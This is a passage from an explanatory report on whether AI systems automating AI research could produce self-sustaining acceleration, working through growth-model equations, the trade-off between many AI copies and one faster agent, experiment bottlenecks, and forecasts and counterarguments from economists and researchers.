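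Measures of finished products are another reason for caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Their results concern software in general, which also has to find customers. An AI laboratory uses its own research code, so it may turn more of its extra code into progress.

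Outsiders can't check most of the evidence from inside the laboratories. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that almost all the empirical evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

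## What growth models and forecasts assume about one worker and many

A company's records can show how much research AI does today, but not whether its help will compound. Economists study this with growth models, which relate the pace of progress to the amount of research effort. Most of these models add up all effort as a single quantity of labour. They don't distinguish one fast worker from a million slow ones, though that difference can determine whether progress speeds up or dies away.

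### The research equation

Many of the models build on one that the economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of chip research, published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. A then improves at the rate

Ȧ = δ × A^φ × L^λ,

where Ȧ is the improvement in A per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant.

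The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, ideas become harder to find and the percentage falls. The exponent λ describes the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss when more researchers work at once. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

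Once AI does research, L depends on A. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, so L grows in proportion to A. Then

Ȧ ∝ A^φ × A^λ = A^(λ+φ).

The percentage growth rate, Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It therefore rises with A only if

λ + φ > 1.

For example, suppose φ is 0.3. If λ is 0.9, the sum is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by 15 per cent every time A doubles. If λ is 0.5, the sum is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, even though AI does all the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this point against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. They distinguish automation from self-sustaining acceleration,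 in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as people or chips.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the AI researchers in this version of the model become cheaper to run, which increases the amount of their labour, but don't become more intelligent. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

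### More copies or a faster worker

The parallelisation penalty applies to people working at the same time. A single researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate a colleague's experiment or need more meetings. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies of a researcher make 100^0.5 = 10 times as much progress as one, while one researcher working 100 times as fast could make up to 100 times as much.

The fast researcher loses most of this advantage if experiments can't be sped up. Suppose that waiting for them originally took 20 per cent of the time. The gain is then only

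1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8.

A developer could also run a moderate number of copies at a moderate speed. Every arrangement in this table has 100 times the original capacity for thinking:

| Copies | Speed of each | Progress with no waiting | Progress if waiting took 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 4 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.8 |

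A single worker is best when there is no waiting, but when there is, the best arrangement is 25 copies, each four times as fast as the original researcher. The example assumes that the gains from copies and speed multiply, and that there are enough machines for all the copies to run their experiments at once.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions about the work. If waiting took only 2 per cent of the time, as Yudkowsky's guess about fast researchers implies, the developer would do best with about two copies. If waiting still took 20 per cent but λ were 0.8, the developer would do best to put all the capacity into copies, and 100 copies would make about 40 times as much progress as one.

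Speed also changes the condition for acceleration. If developers use all efficiency gains to run more copies, Ȧ is proportional to A^(φ+λ). If they use the gains to make one worker faster, and that worker never has to wait, Ȧ is proportional to A^(φ+1). With φ at 0.3 and λ at 0.5, the growth rate of A falls over time in the first case and rises in the second.

Waiting soon ends that acceleration too. If waiting takes 20 per cent of the time at the start, the growth rate stops rising once the worker reaches about 1.7 times its original speed. Speeding up one copy is also harder in practice, because chips can more easily run many copies side by side than run one much faster. A single self-improving agent therefore benefits most when thinking takes up nearly all the time and efficiency gains readily make it faster.

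### How strong the feedback is now

λ and φ are hard to measure separately, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, which in the notation above is λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, this return exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1. While progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the return at about the threshold of 1.

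This figure can't show whether one fast worker would do better than many. If λ and φ are both 0.5, the return is 1 and 100 copies make 10 times as much progress as one. If λ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1, the return is still 1, but 100 copies make 63 times as much progress as one. The λ of 0.5 in the table is therefore only an illustration.

The simplest model also assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and require three quantities to have a product greater than 1:

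- the return to research;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to software efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Past data suggest that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, which makes the last quantity 6.5. With a return to research of 1, acceleration therefore requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least

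1/6.5 ≈ 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from engineers' reports about working with AI, that the true figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

Different estimates of past progress could reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process has risen tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so a figure of 9 per cent would exceed it. Another study found only a 2.5-fold annual improvement in the initial training of the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing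 faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The same paper includes a way to compare better workers with more workers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest representing useful AI labour as

K × C^γ,

where K is the computing spent on running AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ says how much capability counts relative to numbers. Earlier studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 when log C is the Epoch index. One additional point would then be worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so using the gain to train a better model would be worth as much as having two to four times as many copies of the old one.

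These figures are very rough because they come from combining two studies of older models. The formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That may be reasonable for fixing thousands of compiler errors, but it would be wrong for a problem that needs an insight none of the weak researchers can have.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training requires two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress would be quick for a time and then stall until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect it to be most likely where results are easy to check, such as when an agent speeds up a piece of code.

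### How far the loop has to extend

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which Ord cites, distinguishes loops in which AI improves only software, those in which it also improves chip design, and those in which it also expands chip production. As the loop extends to chip design and production, the self-improving system includes more of the economy.

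A software loop can run within one project, because the project already owns or rents the chips and can test and use an improvement without anyone else's help. Either one agent or many copies could run such a loop.

A project that designs better chips still depends on the chip supply chain, even if it employs no human designers. If AI has to expand production too, the self-improvement loop includes factories, power stations and the companies that equip them. "One system" could then only mean the world economy or a project that controlled all of these.

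Cunningham and colleagues also include wider economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Acceleration requires the strengths of the software loop and these economic loops to add up to more than 1. If the software loop contributes 0.6, as in their rough estimate, the economic loops have to contribute more than 0.4. Adding the economic loops could therefore produce an acceleration that software alone could not, although Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to be slower.

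Their model can represent either the whole economy or a single AI company. For a company, economic output means revenue, and the company can buy more chips instead of making them. This is close to Hall's picture of an AI that earns money and buys its upgrades. The loop can be strong even if the company never improves a chip design, but rivals with growing revenue can benefit from the same kind of loop.

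A software loop might also improve only a narrow range of abilities. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital or a chip factory. A project might then pull far ahead in AI research while having only a modest effect on the economy, in which case it would not outpace the rest of the world in Hanson's sense.

### The time each round takes

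The research equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a round of work before the next version can build on it. Ord argues that the time each round takes, called the generation time, matters more than the size of the improvement in each round.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

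2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time the computers are infinitely fast. This is a model of faster workers, since each doubling shortens the time they need for the next one.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because manufacturing the chips takes that long. The first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that there are four doublings a year, so computers become 16 times as fast every year, but their speed never becomes infinite. Adding more researchers wouldn't change this, because the limit is on manufacturing.

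Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a faster exponential. Later, capability levels off as the AI approaches some limit on what it can achieve.

Rounds of self-improvement are shortest when an AI redesigns its own scaffold, but Ord expects the gains to run out soon if the model stays the same. One agent working only on its scaffold therefore probably has the least room to improve.

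Ord also warns against reading too much into a brief acceleration. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, it would always remain finite even if the pattern continued, though it may look as if it is heading for infinity. Measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens later. AI could also be disruptive without an explosion, since if it made research a steady ten times as fast, developers would achieve a decade's progress every year.

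### One large system or a population

In the usual form of the research equation, λ is at most 1, so 100 researchers can never achieve more than 100 times as much as one. In Becker and Murphy's model they can, because people in a larger team can specialise. The equation therefore assumes that gains from specialisation never outweigh losses from duplication and coordination, even in a small group.

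Ord considers an exception in which researchers help each other, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each researcher in a group of a million would then contribute twice as much as one in a group of a thousand. If the number of AI researchers also grew with their output, growth would be faster than exponential but would not become infinite in a finite time. He cautions that even slight duplication, or a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, could cancel the effect.

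*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, discusses how AI might get from human level to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It describes three ways AI could repeatedly improve itself: by improving its own code and hardware, by producing knowledge and training data that later systems learn from, or by dividing labour among groups of AIs.

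The last of these differs from simply adding copies. Specialists work more efficiently, which frees resources for more members and narrower specialities, and these make the group more efficient still. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, and remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's AI groups divide labour as human groups do, since the members are usually copies of one general model and gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. They see arguments on both sides about whether this will change.

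Because copies of an AI system can exchange far more information than human staff, an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker, and the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But Genewein and colleagues leave open whether extra computing is better used for more copies or for larger models, including, at the extreme, a single monolithic system. They also ask which tasks a group could do better than its individual members, and don't expect it to do better at all of them.

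AI learns mostly from concepts people have already formed, and it may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a language model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. They suggest that groups might become superhuman even if each member stayed at human level. That seems likely for work people know how to divide up, but it is less obvious for inventing a concept, since a million copies with the same limitation might all miss it.

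### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of showing that growth will stay very fast until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Showing that growth is fast now isn't enough.

His main evidence is that ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also cites the falling productivity of chip research.

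Genewein and colleagues reply that training more human researchers takes years, whereas a company with enough computing power could add AI researchers within hours or weeks. They estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient software together increase the effective computing available to AI about tenfold each year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers could grow 18-fold in about 15 months, the same increase in researchers that sustaining Moore's law has required since the 1970s.

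This addresses the worry about the supply of researchers better than the worry about what they would achieve. The chip industry added its researchers over four decades, and a company that added them in 15 months might duplicate more work. A one-off increase also doesn't stop ideas from getting harder to find afterwards. Genewein and colleagues accept that the extra researchers would still have to run experiments, including some they couldn't speed up.

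In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, the software engineer Steve Newman points out that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce growing gains. If a company spends $5 million on a better process that saves $300,000 a year, it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost, so the savings can't pay for ever more research. Teachers also train other teachers, but this hasn't caused an explosion in the quality of teaching.

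Newman estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research would be like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 per cent would be like multiplying it by ten. With full automation, he guesses that the workforce might be 100 times as large. He imagines the self-improving system as about 140,000 copies of an AI researcher that work around the clock and concentrate better than people, so that they do the work of about a million people, 100 times the 10,000 who contribute to a leading AI.

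Most of these researchers would have more ideas than they could test. Experiments already take up most of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments, but their results are inconclusive.

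Better researchers might ease the shortage even though more researchers can't. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers need 20 to find one improvement. They find five improvements a month, and hiring more people of the same ability doesn't help. A researcher who needed only five experiments for each improvement would find 20 a month. Newman accepts that superhuman AI might learn more from each experiment, or predict from small models how a large one will behave. He thinks this might produce rapid acceleration, but that the growing difficulty of further progress might prevent it.

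Some of Newman's essay is out of date. He thought AI could take over little of the work of AI research, but it now writes most of the code at Anthropic. He suggested watching for AI that does higher-level work, such as improving training algorithms or designing new kinds of network. He also suggested checking whether progress continues without ever-larger budgets, which is similar to what Cunningham and colleagues are trying to estimate.

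### Forecasts of a larger workforce

Forecasts based on these models are mostly about populations of AI workers. Newman links to an estimate that by 2030 AI workers could be equivalent to 1.8 million people working at human speed. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. They also calculate that effective computing will have grown about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade if current trends last until then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a 100-fold increase in the automated research workforce after full automation, even if software efficiency improves no faster than it does now.

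The parallelisation penalty makes a large difference to what such a workforce could achieve. The table shows the immediate effect on the pace of progress, before ideas become any harder to find, and assumes that all the extra computing goes into running researchers:

| Projection | Increase in AI labour | Increase in progress if λ = 0.9 | Increase in progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI population after one year | 25 times | 18 times | 5 times |
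| Workforce after full automation | 100 times | 63 times | 10 times |
| Effective computing by the end of the decade | 1,000 times | about 500 times | 32 times |

These projections concern copies of one or more models, and none requires a single agent that can do the whole job. The last one concerns computing across the industry, of which a company would have only a share. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also warns that limits on data or on computing for experiments may slow the software loop.

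Genewein and colleagues think it would be a mistake to dismiss superintelligence within a decade or two. They expect, with low confidence, that if AI reaches human level, it will progress fairly smoothly to at least a weak form of superintelligence. Part of their reasoning is that large groups of models could keep improving even if individual models stopped. Their forecast could therefore come true even if no single agent ever redesigns itself alone.

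Newman, by contrast, thought a rapid takeoff unlikely in the near to medium term. Cunningham and colleagues give no date, but they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, since the feedback seems to be strengthening. Their estimate covers the whole research process, including human staff and the computing used for experiments, so a product above 1 would be evidence about a project or an industry rather than a single agent.

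Thorstad warns about dates that come from extending a curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The model fitted the past well, and the population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and the projections Thorstad cites have the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.
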